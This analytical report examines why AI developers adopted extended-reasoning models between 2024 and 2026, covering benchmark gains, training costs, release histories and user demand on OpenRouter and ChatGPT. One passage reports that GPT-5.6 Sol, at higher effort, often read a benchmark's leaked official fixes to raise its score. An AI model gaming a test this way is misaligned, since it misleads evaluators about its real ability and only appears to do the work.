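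To take invented numbers, suppose the curve reaches 50% at GPT-4o's compute and 75% at ten times as much. A reasoning model that scored 75% would then have a gain of 10x. The method is weak near the top of the curve, where the curve is almost flat and a small error in the score changes the estimate a lot. If the curve is a standard logistic one, raising the score from 75% to 77% would raise the estimate only from 10x to about 13x, but raising it from 95% to 97% would triple it, from about 480x to about 1,460x.

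Epoch estimated that o1 at high effort improved on GPT-4o's GPQA Diamond score by as much as about 9x the training compute would have. OpenAI probably used less than 20% more training compute on o1 than on GPT-4o, though o1 takes more compute to run. Epoch repeated the calculation for two mathematics tests, for other OpenAI models up to o3, and for Anthropic's move from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x. Epoch thought the shift to reasoning was plausibly a bigger advance than the transformer on these benchmarks.

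Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with extended reasoning on or off, so Epoch could split the gain into two parts. The improvement from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 with reasoning off comes from training, and the further improvement with reasoning on comes from longer reasoning. The two contributed roughly equally, and because they multiply, an even split of a 10x gain would be about 3.2x each. Comparing one model with reasoning on and off measures only the gain from longer reasoning, because the model keeps what it learned in reasoning training even with reasoning off. A developer that capped the length of reasoning would also keep the gain from training.

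Epoch had serious doubts about its calculation, which assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. Anthropic has not confirmed this, and OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. The even split is also less clear than it appears, because Claude 3.7 with reasoning off already wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5. Some of the gain Epoch attributed to better training therefore came from more deliberation. Switching reasoning on multiplied the token count by another 10 to 20.

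Pretraining methods improved over the same period, which distorts the curve, and Epoch thought this could make its figure too low. Some models' training data may have included the test questions. Epoch had too few data points to fit curves for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok. DeepSeek would have been a poor case anyway, because it had trained V3, the natural baseline for R1, partly on the output of an earlier version of R1. A 100x gain would not mean that a developer could get the same result by training 100 times longer, since there may not be enough text to train on.

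The estimate spans two orders of magnitude, so it supports only the rough conclusion that, on mathematics and science questions, reasoning was worth far more to these developers than it cost them in training. A figure anywhere near the middle of the range would explain why they all adopted it. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the estimate is a weak guide to how much reasoning adds to a model of late 2026.

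### When more reasoning lowers the score

Sun and colleagues tested eight models on four benchmarks at different effort settings. Higher effort usually raised the total score, but every model failed some command-line tasks at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra high effort, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had previously solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89.

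Chance may account for most of this. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task once per setting, and a model that solves a task half the time will often succeed in one run and fail in the next. On another benchmark, with four runs per task, they found reversals at about the rate chance would produce. A similar doubt applies to *The Reasoning Tax*, which reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 1.7 points on GPQA Diamond between high and maximum effort. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model gained a point. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so either change amounts to only two to four questions.

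Even if the reversals are random, they make it possible to save money. Sun and colleagues ran every task at the lowest effort and repeated it at the highest only if the answer failed a check. With this method, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 88.6% of the command-line tasks, compared with 83.0% at a fixed high setting, and cost 17% less. Some of the improvement must come from the second attempt. Customers with a reliable way to check answers need deep reasoning for only part of their work, but many customers lack one.

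Sun and colleagues also found that, of ten groups of behaviour, agents' evaluation of their own work grew the most with extra effort. On command-line tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort, its checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 per task. This agrees with smaller experiments by Gandhi and colleagues, in which training strengthened checking and backtracking more than anything resembling planning.

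Some of the extra effort went into looking up answers instead of working them out. One software benchmark accidentally included the official fixes in its project history. GPT-5.6 Sol read the relevant fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at extra high. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Comparisons of effort on the original benchmark therefore exaggerate the value of reasoning. Looking up a fix to get a higher score is a kind of planning, but customers would not want it.

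Much of what agents write seems to be unnecessary. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model mark passages that repeated known information or did nothing for the task. They then removed 41% to 46% of the open model Kimi K3's reasoning while it was working, and its performance largely held up. In a related test on software tasks, deleting the marked passages from earlier turns significantly changed the model's next action in 3% of cases, compared with 25% for deleting all the earlier reasoning. A passage that is useless later may still have helped in the turn that produced it, so these results do not prove that Kimi K3 could have skipped nearly half of its computation.

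The evidence that reasoning can lower accuracy is stronger in studies designed to look for this effect. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested models on trivial problems surrounded by distracting material. A typical question mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right with little or no reasoning. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%, and to about 80% when the distraction was computer code. Its written reasoning often reached the simple answer, then went back to the irrelevant details.

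Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning either by setting a budget for the model or by collecting five answers to each question and ranking them by length. When they ranked DeepSeek R1's answers, its accuracy on the hardest version of the fruit problem fell from 70% to 30% with longer reasoning, but this pattern did not appear when they set budgets. Ranking cannot show that longer reasoning caused the errors, because an attempt that has already gone wrong may run longer. Claude Opus 4's decline is more convincing because it appeared under both methods. OpenAI's o3's accuracy held steady on the same problem when they set its budget. Longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, so the decline may be uncommon outside prompts full of irrelevant material.

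More reasoning can still lower the scores of some newer models. On *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, higher effort raised the accuracy of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered that of a Gemini model from 15.5% to 8.0%. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), five of six models improved by 2.7 to 5.7 points at high effort, while Kimi K3.1 Pro lost 3.7. On tasks that required it to take the initiative, Kimi wrote 26% more at high effort but used its tools 54 times per run instead of 89, and its success rate fell from 52% to 27%.

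Deliberation also takes time, which some tasks don't allow. *LOLPlay* (2026) has models play parts of League of Legends, a fast computer game that continues while they reason. OpenAI's Astra completed 9 of 36 tasks at low effort and 6 at high effort, and its response time more than doubled at high effort. Neither of the other two models did better at high effort than at low. The numbers are small, but slow responses would also be a problem in driving or answering telephone calls.

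### Faster progress since reasoning models arrived

If reasoning is worth as much as the mathematics scores suggest, AI progress should have sped up when developers adopted it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for this speed-up in four measures: Epoch's general capabilities index, a mathematics index, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, and the time horizons published by the evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

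Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the results up to a certain date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, and repeated the test with later dates. On every measure except WeirdML, separate straight lines for reasoning models and the rest did better than a single line. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. The faster improvement matters more for competition than the initial jump because, if reasoning caused it, a developer without reasoning would fall further behind every year instead of staying a fixed distance behind.

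The data cannot establish that reasoning was the cause. Within a few months, developers began using more computation at run time, relying more on reinforcement learning, and having their models write out reasoning. These changes appeared in largely the same models, so fitting a curve cannot separate their effects. Several curves that bend steadily upwards, with no sudden change in 2024, also predicted the results well. The slower trend for models without reasoning may also be misleading, because once developers had moved their money and best researchers to reasoning, those models would have improved more slowly whatever their potential.

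WeirdML is an exception. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and a single straight line fitted their progress best. Developers had not concentrated on training for such conditions, which might explain why progress did not visibly accelerate with reasoning models. Epoch also had only about a year of earlier data for WeirdML, so it could have missed an acceleration.

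### What checkable answers leave out

The three measures that sped up draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Both developers doing reinforcement learning and testers building benchmarks prefer such tasks because they are easy to score reliably. Benchmarks therefore overrepresent the tasks at which reasoning models excel. Epoch expects the benefits to spread to other tasks but to remain larger where answers are easy to check.

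Testers have started to correct for this. Artificial Analysis now gives a quarter of its index to office work, including business projects that run over several simulated weeks. Language models judge the resulting documents, partly by comparing the quality of the analysis. On an earlier set of tests that also included such projects, GPT-5.6 Sol's sub-scores for finance, strategy, legal work and economics were 19 to 22 points higher at maximum effort than with reasoning off. These sub-scores come from mostly the same tests, and a language model may rate a thorough-looking document higher than a client would. Even so, reasoning seems to help well beyond problems with a single right answer.

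None of these comparisons isolates the effect of planning, because switching reasoning off also removes written calculation, checking and backtracking. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 63-point drop on a mathematics competition combines all these losses, so a rule that stopped it only from weighing courses of action could lower its score by roughly 63 points at most. This limit does not carry over to agents. An agent with reasoning off can still plan, because it chooses each command in light of the last result. A rule that prevented this could lower scores by far more than the 3 to 9 points lost in DeepSeek's software tests.

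## What developers built and what they abandoned, 2024 to 2026

Higher scores gave developers a reason to adopt reasoning, but the argument from adoption also depends on what they gave up for it. Its premises are that developers could have kept selling models that answer at once, and that they paid heavily to move to extended reasoning. Their releases support the first premise well. The second is weaker for the period when most of them made the move, because adding reasoning to an existing model was cheap by then.

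### The sequence of releases

Developers have sold reasoning as separate models, as an option within general models, and as a built-in feature that customers cannot switch off. The table lists the main releases and some notable models that do not reason before answering.

| Date | Model | Extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI o1-preview | Always on, in a separate model |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Always on, in a separate model |
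| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Optional |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | None |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Always on |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | None |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | None |
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 | Always on, in a separate model |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | None |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Always on for programmers, while ChatGPT sent some requests to a fast model |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Always on, in a separate model |
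| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Optional, and off by default |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Optional, with five or six effort settings |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Always on |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Always on |
| On sale by November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Always on |

Anthropic describes reasoning in Claude Fable 5.2 as "always on", meaning that customers cannot switch it off. The model may still skip reasoning on some requests, but according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, earlier Claude models that work the same way almost always reason at their default effort.

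OpenAI went back and forth on whether reasoning should be optional. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers, OpenAI's reasoning models before GPT-5.1 had no setting to turn reasoning off. GPT-5.1 had one, and reasoning was off by default. By GPT-5.5 the default was medium effort, and in GPT-6 Astra reasoning can't be turned off. GPT-5.1 is the closest any model in the table comes to reversing the shift, and the change lasted only a few releases.

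OpenAI's announcements are a poor guide to what it did. In a February 2025 roadmap, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-4.5 "our last non-chain-of-thought model" and ruled out releasing o3 as a separate product (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Two months later the company released both o3 and GPT-4.1, which answers without extended reasoning.

OpenAI will close o3 to outside programmers on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, 21 months after GPT-4.1's release. OpenAI could evidently keep selling a model that answered at once, and will have sold it for longer than o3, its best reasoning model released the same month. But it stopped building successors of the same kind, and it recommends that GPT-4.1 users move to GPT-6 Luna, a small reasoning model whose reasoning can be turned off.

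### What reasoning training cost

In May 2025 Epoch AI examined how much computation developers were putting into reasoning training. OpenAI had used ten times as much for o3 as for o1, which it had released only four months earlier. The figure comes from a chart in OpenAI's o3 announcement, and the presenters did not say whether it covered all training or only reasoning training. The chart included an early version of o1 that had used a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A model with so little total training would have done very badly, so Epoch inferred that the figure covered only reasoning training.

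At first, reinforcement learning for reasoning models was small in scale compared with pretraining. R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, roughly a fifth as much as pretraining its base model. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1 and o1, and its reinforcement learning took less than 1% of the compute that Meta had spent on pretraining the original model. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, reinforcement learning took less than 0.01% of the compute used for pretraining. Microsoft ran 90 training steps, and in each step the model made 8 attempts at each of 64 problems.

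Before applying reinforcement learning, Nvidia and Microsoft trained their models on reasoning generated by existing reasoning models, R1 for Nvidia and o3-mini for Microsoft. OpenAI did not have this advantage. Later developers could therefore get much of the benefit at little expense.

This weakens the second premise, because a developer that spends $1 million on reasoning shows only that it expects to gain at least that much. Epoch quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who similarly wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working quickly to raise that spending to hundreds of millions and billions. Spending on that scale would be much better evidence of how highly developers value reasoning.

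Epoch forecast that such rapid growth could continue for only about a year. Suppose reasoning training starts at R1's level, which Epoch put at 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and the largest training runs use 10²⁶, about 170 times as many. Growth of 10x every four months is 1,000x a year. The largest runs grow about 4x a year, so reasoning training gains on them by a factor of 250 a year and catches up after about 11 months. After that, it can grow no faster than the largest runs.

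At least one developer, xAI, got there sooner. It announced in July 2025 that it had trained Grok 4's reasoning on the scale of pretraining. That autumn, the cost of effective post-training (all training after pretraining, including reasoning training) was becoming comparable with that of pretraining, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer. The article also says that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, so a very large budget did not guarantee a lead. Outsiders can't easily date the slowdown because developers keep most of these budgets private, but the cheap early phase had clearly ended for the leading companies by late 2025.

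Developers also pay for more than the final training run, since they may have to run many experiments to find out which problems and rewards work. According to Epoch AI, press reports indicate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training final models or serving customers. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing that year and was projected to spend $9 billion in 2025. Those figures cover all its research, so they are only upper limits on its spending on reasoning.

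### Copying a published recipe

If a method is public and cheap, companies may adopt it mainly because others have. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI*, a review of 2025, calls R1 a turning point and finds that nearly every major lab had adopted reasoning by year's end.

However, imitation of R1 cannot explain the first wave. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet five weeks after R1, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about nine weeks after it, which left very little time to train and test a new kind of model from scratch. Google had already offered an experimental reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2024. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1.

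These companies may well have been following o1. OpenAI had hidden its method but published charts showing that o1's scores rose steadily with more training and more computation per question. A rival that responded to those charts was acting on evidence that reasoning improved performance, rather than copying a fashion.

R1 probably mattered more for companies further from the frontier. Artificial Analysis lists the latest models of seven South Korean developers, most of them competing for government support, and five of the seven are reasoning models. By then, any of these developers could read DeepSeek's method, download R1 and train on its output. Their choices are weak evidence of demand, because reasoning cost little to add and their competitors had it too.

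### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model, on 27 February 2025. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of models being retired, the company gave programmers notice 46 days later and cut off their access on 14 July. At first, this seems to be a clear case of a developer abandoning a model because it did not reason.

OpenAI told programmers using GPT-4.5 to switch to GPT-4.1, which also doesn't reason before answering. It retired o1-preview, a reasoning model, around the same time, with both the notice and the shutdown coming two weeks after those for GPT-4.5. Both models were previews, which OpenAI may retire at short notice. The end of GPT-4.5 is therefore no more a verdict against direct answers than the end of o1-preview is a verdict against reasoning.

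Price better explains why OpenAI decided to stop offering GPT-4.5 to developers. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood lists the model at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times his figures for GPT-4o. An OpenAI spokesperson cited by Techzine said that GPT-4.1 was as good or better in important areas at a much lower cost, and that the company wanted to concentrate on future models. GPT-4.5 stayed available to paying ChatGPT users. Some programmers objected to losing it, including one quoted by VentureBeat who considered it OpenAI's best non-reasoning model on every benchmark.

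OpenAI had doubts about selling it from the start. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) warns that the company might not keep offering such an expensive model to programmers. The announcement also compares it with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics competition) | 36.7 | 9.3 | 87.3 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 71.4 | 53.6 | 79.7 |
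| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 38.0 | 30.7 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance software jobs) | 32.6 | 23.3 | 10.8 |
| MMMLU (academic knowledge in several languages) | 85.1 | 81.5 | 81.1 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, so OpenAI's huge investment in pretraining had produced a better model. GPT-4.5 also completed three times as many freelance jobs as o3-mini, a small reasoning model. But o3-mini was far ahead in mathematics and comfortably ahead in science, despite GPT-4.5's extra knowledge.

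Many people took GPT-4.5 as a sign that pretraining had run its course. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) attributes the industry's turn to reasoning models to diminishing returns from pretraining. The Decoder reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said GPT-4.5 proved scaling still worked and had improved about as much as he expected. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow tested this by fitting a trend to eight Llama 3 models of different sizes and extending it to GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 fell on the trend or slightly above it.

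These accounts are compatible, because developers could sensibly move their money to reasoning even if pretraining still worked. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds ten points to a score. A developer pays $2 million for one gain of ten points, $20 million for the next and $200 million for the one after that. The last model fits the trend, but it is a bad purchase if the developer can get the same ten points another way for $2 million.

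### Why GPT-5 used less training compute

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, is an example of this calculation. It probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas earlier generations of GPT had each used around 100 times as much as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) sets out the likely reasons.

Until September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In Epoch's illustration, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, but with the new reasoning techniques OpenAI could reach the same overall performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training budget. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate that varies with the benchmark and leaves out the cost of experiments.

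That does not explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch, OpenAI ran out of time. Post-training a larger model requires more high-quality problems and more experiments, each of which takes longer. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, but Epoch was unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and used it to train a small one.

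Chips were also scarce. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that at the start of 2025 OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs, the processors that train and run these models. Continuing the old trend would have taken at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for months. The company also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments.

GPT-5 is therefore good evidence that reasoning was the cheapest and fastest way to improve a model in 2025. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it had learned to use reasoning training at that scale. If Epoch's estimate is right, a company that gave up reasoning in 2025 would have needed about ten times the pretraining to keep up, and might not have been able to find enough chips. However, giving up reasoning is far more drastic than limiting planning, and the estimate can't be used to work out how much extra pretraining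 a limit on planning alone would require.

### Llama 4 and Kimi K2

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 without extended reasoning. According to Artificial Analysis, the company then reorganised its AI work and released no other language model that year. Its next model family, Muse, has reasoning effort settings, and Meta introduced the most capable versions in October 2026.

Llama 4's lack of reasoning does not fully explain its failure. Epoch notes that Behemoth, the largest version, used more than three times as much training compute as GPT-4 but did not clearly beat the best models from other companies. Meta had also said that a reasoning version was on its way, so it was late to adopt reasoning rather than opposed to it. GPT-4.1 came out in the same month, also without reasoning, yet OpenAI sold it for nearly two years.

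Kimi K2 is a better natural experiment because less changed between the versions. Moonshot released it in July 2025 as an open model with about a trillion parameters that could use tools but did not reason at length. Moonshot already knew how to train a reasoning model, having built Kimi k1.5, but chose to release K2 without that training. Four months later it released Kimi K2 Thinking, with the same basic design and about the same size. Artificial Analysis includes K2 Thinking in its chart of the leading open models over time.

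The comparison is imperfect because Moonshot also trained the later version to carry out longer series of actions with tools. Still, it shows that a developer could release a strong model first and add reasoning within months, without pretraining a new one. Moonshot's more recent Kimi K3.1 Pro always reasons, at maximum effort unless the user lowers it, according to Tinfoil, a company that hosts open models.

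These cases suggest that developers who released a model without reasoning soon added it, and that adding it cost so little that waiting was pointless. They are weak evidence that releasing a model without reasoning is fatal.

### Rankings and defaults

Developers may also have built reasoning models because they feared falling in public rankings. The best-known rankings favour mathematics, science and programming, where reasoning helps most, so a developer without a reasoning model would look worse than its customers' experience might justify. Rivals certainly influence what developers release and when. For example, 9to5Mac describes GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, as the product of a "code red" at OpenAI in response to Gemini.

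GPT-5.1 had reasoning off by default, with high effort available on request, but OpenAI then raised the default to medium. The default doesn't affect scores that testers obtain at maximum effort, so a developer that cared only about rankings could have left reasoning off for everyone else. The higher default also makes ordinary requests slower and more expensive, so OpenAI presumably thought it would give customers better results. OpenAI also had a financial interest in the change, because customers pay for reasoning tokens.

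OpenAI has also kept working on qualities that these rankings mostly do not measure. It released fast "Instant" versions of its models well into 2026, and 9to5Mac reports that GPT-5.3 Instant was meant to fix ChatGPT's "cringe" tone. Rankings probably sped up the adoption of reasoning, especially among smaller developers that needed a good score to attract attention, but they do not explain why reasoning became the default in daily use.

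### Models that still answer at once

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic still sell models with an off setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and a compatibility table from Anthropic show which ones:

| Developer | Reasoning always on | Customers can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5, at high effort or below |

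Customers can switch off Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning at the start of a response, but not its reasoning between tool calls.

The option to switch reasoning off survives mainly in smaller, cheaper models and is disappearing from mid-range ones. Customers could switch reasoning off in GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol but not in GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work, so OpenAI no longer reserves reasoning for unusually hard problems. It may have dropped the setting because few customers used it, or because a model needs separate training to perform well without reasoning. With reasoning off, DeepSeek's V4 Pro did worse in mathematics than the smaller model in its family, which suggests that such training is easy to neglect.

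A product with "fast" in its name or a low price may still reason before it answers. OpenAI's Fast and Ultrafast modes run GPT-6 Astra on a quicker service, and Astra still reasons in both. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents Google's cheaper model as suitable for complex coding and analysis.

The claim of a wholesale shift is therefore accurate for OpenAI's and Anthropic's most capable models but not for their full ranges. Both companies still expect enough demand for immediate answers to keep offering them, and a limit on deliberation would hurt them least in that part of the market. Even with their most capable models, they compete partly on using less deliberation. OpenAI advertises GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol as achieving better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Some of that reduction may come from more efficient reasoning and some from reasoning the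 models no longer write out, but either way OpenAI is treating long written reasoning as something to cut.

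## What users and buyers chose

The argument from adoption also requires that reasoning earns money, so customers' choices matter, but the evidence about them conflicts. During 2025, reasoning models went from almost no use to more than half of all use on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to hundreds of models. That December, OpenAI stopped automatically sending free ChatGPT users' harder questions to reasoning models, reportedly because the feature had driven people away. Much of the conflict is explained by differences between people who write software and people who chat.

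### Reasoning models on OpenRouter

The OpenRouter figures come from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which shares its title with Artificial Analysis' review. The OpenRouter study covers more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. OpenRouter logs which model each customer selects and the number of input and output tokens. The researchers could not see the text itself, though a classifier labelled about 0.25% of prompts by topic.

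Reasoning models handled a negligible share of tokens at the start of 2025 and over 50% by the end of the study. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 handled the most, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers conclude that users increasingly prefer models that can keep track of a task and follow several steps of logic.

The measure doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it counts every token that passes through a reasoning model, including the customer's prompt. By late 2025 the average request on OpenRouter had about 6,000 tokens of prompt and 400 of output, including any reasoning. Even if all the output had been reasoning, it would have made up only about 6% of the tokens.

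The share can also rise without any change in demand, because developers stop releasing other kinds of model. A programmer who moved from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Pro because it wrote better code is counted as choosing reasoning, although she could not have bought the new model without it. The same figure for late 2026 would be even less informative, since users can no longer turn off reasoning in OpenAI's and Anthropic's most capable models.

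Counting tokens also gives long requests more weight. Prompts for programming routinely exceed 20,000 tokens, and a request of that length counts as much as 20 chats of 1,000 tokens each. Programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% in late 2025. Much of the apparent shift to reasoning models may therefore reflect growth in programming, which users happened to do with reasoning models.

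OpenRouter's customers are not typical users, since many are developers. The data also leave out ChatGPT, companies' internal systems and models that people run on their own machines. The researchers work for OpenRouter, which sells access to models, and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. Both companies gain if readers believe that demand is growing, which is a reason to be more cautious about the researchers' claims about what users prefer than about their token counts.

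Comparisons between particular models are more useful, because OpenRouter's customers can switch easily. Customers made heavy use of both Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has optional reasoning, and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3, which does not reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost an average of $1.96 per million tokens, while DeepSeek V3 cost $0.39 and had about half as much use. GPT-5 Pro, which offered the most extensive reasoning on sale, cost about $35 and had less than a two-thousandth of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's use, though OpenAI had only recently released it.

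### ChatGPT's router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT that works behind the scenes to switch to deeper reasoning when needed (Fortune, 2025). Shortly afterwards, Sam Altman reported that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the $20 Plus plan (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*).

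Before the router, Plus subscribers had to pick a reasoning model from a menu, and few did, even though they had already paid for their subscription. The Decoder points out that most users do not know that the models differ, and many who do cannot tell which one suits their question. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that subscribers disliked reasoning. After the router arrived, OpenAI's software was making many of the choices, so the increase in use is equally weak evidence that subscribers wanted it.

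OpenAI soon let people override the router by choosing between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes. Altman expected most users to want Auto, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. But on 11 December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for free users and subscribers to Go, its $5 plan, according to the release note quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model, unless they selected a reasoning model themselves. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

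A source told WIRED, according to The Decoder, that the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day because reasoning models can take minutes to answer a complex question. OpenAI told WIRED that feedback showed free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience.

Both accounts suggest that casual users cared more about speed than about better answers, but neither is strong evidence. WIRED's source is anonymous, and OpenAI also had a financial motive, since reasoning costs it more and free users do not pay for tokens. Either explanation would fit its decision to keep the router for Plus and Pro. OpenAI had also added an "Answer now" button that cuts reasoning short, which suggests that people complained about waiting, though the button also saves OpenAI money.

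If WIRED's source is right, a noticeable number of free users apparently thought the reasoning model's answers weren't worth the wait, and price can't explain this because they paid nothing. Some of those waits may have been for questions that didn't need reasoning. Sun and colleagues let models choose their own reasoning effort after reading a task description, and the results were not consistently better than choosing at random. OpenAI's router may have chosen better, but it also had to judge a question before any model had tried to answer it. OpenAI said it might bring the feature back for free users once the technology improved.

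Since then, OpenAI has given users more ways to ask for reasoning. In August 2026 it made GPT-5.6 Luna the default model, removed the limit on free text chats and gave free users a Think button, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats*. Subscribers have a slider that, with GPT-6 selected, runs from Instant through Medium and High to Extra High. A separate Pro option uses the larger GPT-6 Astra. The options vary by plan. ChatGPT's voice mode gained the same controls in September 2026, according to OpenAI (2026).

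People who press Think knowingly accept a wait, so the button is a far better test of demand than the router was. If OpenAI published how often people press it when asking free questions, that figure would be among the best evidence on casual users.

### Coders, professionals and casual users

OpenRouter's figures count tokens, while the ChatGPT figures measure how many people use reasoning, and a few heavy users can account for most of the tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. That is nearly half a percent of the world's total, based on the global rate that Epoch takes from the newsletter Exponential View. Reasoning models can therefore handle most of the tokens even if most people rarely use them.

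Coders and casual users also bear different costs when a model reasons. Sun and colleagues add the value of the user's time to the bill:

full cost = bill + w × N / (3,600 × r)

N is the number of tokens the model writes, r is its speed in tokens per second, and w is an hourly wage, set at the American average of $33.54. If a model writes 10,000 tokens at 50 tokens a second, the user waits 200 seconds, which is worth $1.86 at that wage. The tokens cost $0.30 at $30 per million output tokens, the list price of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026.

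In Sun and colleagues' example of GPT-5.6 Terra working on the command line, waiting made up more than 80% of the full cost at every setting they compared. But the formula assumes that the user does nothing else while waiting. A programmer who starts an agent and turns to another job loses much less, and one who leaves it running overnight loses almost nothing. Someone in the middle of a conversation has to sit through the whole delay. A TechRadar writer who gets distracted after ten seconds would use ChatGPT's Thinking mode to ask how long memory prices will stay high, but Instant to ask for the average speed of a jumbo jet.

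Customers have spent most freely on coding and agent work. Anthropic's models took more than 60% of spending on programming through OpenRouter for most of the period that Aubakirova and colleagues studied, despite their high prices. Programming and technology accounted for over 80% of the tokens sent to those models. Coders can run a program to see whether it works, so they have a better idea than most customers of what they got for their money. However, reasoning was optional in several of these models, so the spending reflects the quality of the whole model and doesn't isolate the contribution of reasoning.

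The evidence on professional users outside programming is less clear. On OpenRouter, finance, health and academic work had high costs per token but low volumes, which suggests that people will pay for a good answer when a mistake would be serious. Even ChatGPT's settings for work are fairly modest. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) say that some Plus and Pro users of ChatGPT Work would get GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort by default, instead of the larger GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort.

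Professionals may be willing to pay for reasoning without benefiting from it. *The Price of Thought* (2026) tested reasoning in stock trading, where the value of an answer can be measured in money. More effort changed which shares the models picked but did not steadily raise returns after costs. At maximum effort, DeepSeek's model used identifiable news better than at high effort, but it still earned no more than with reasoning off. Trading is an unusually hard test because share prices may already reflect whatever a model can work out from public news.

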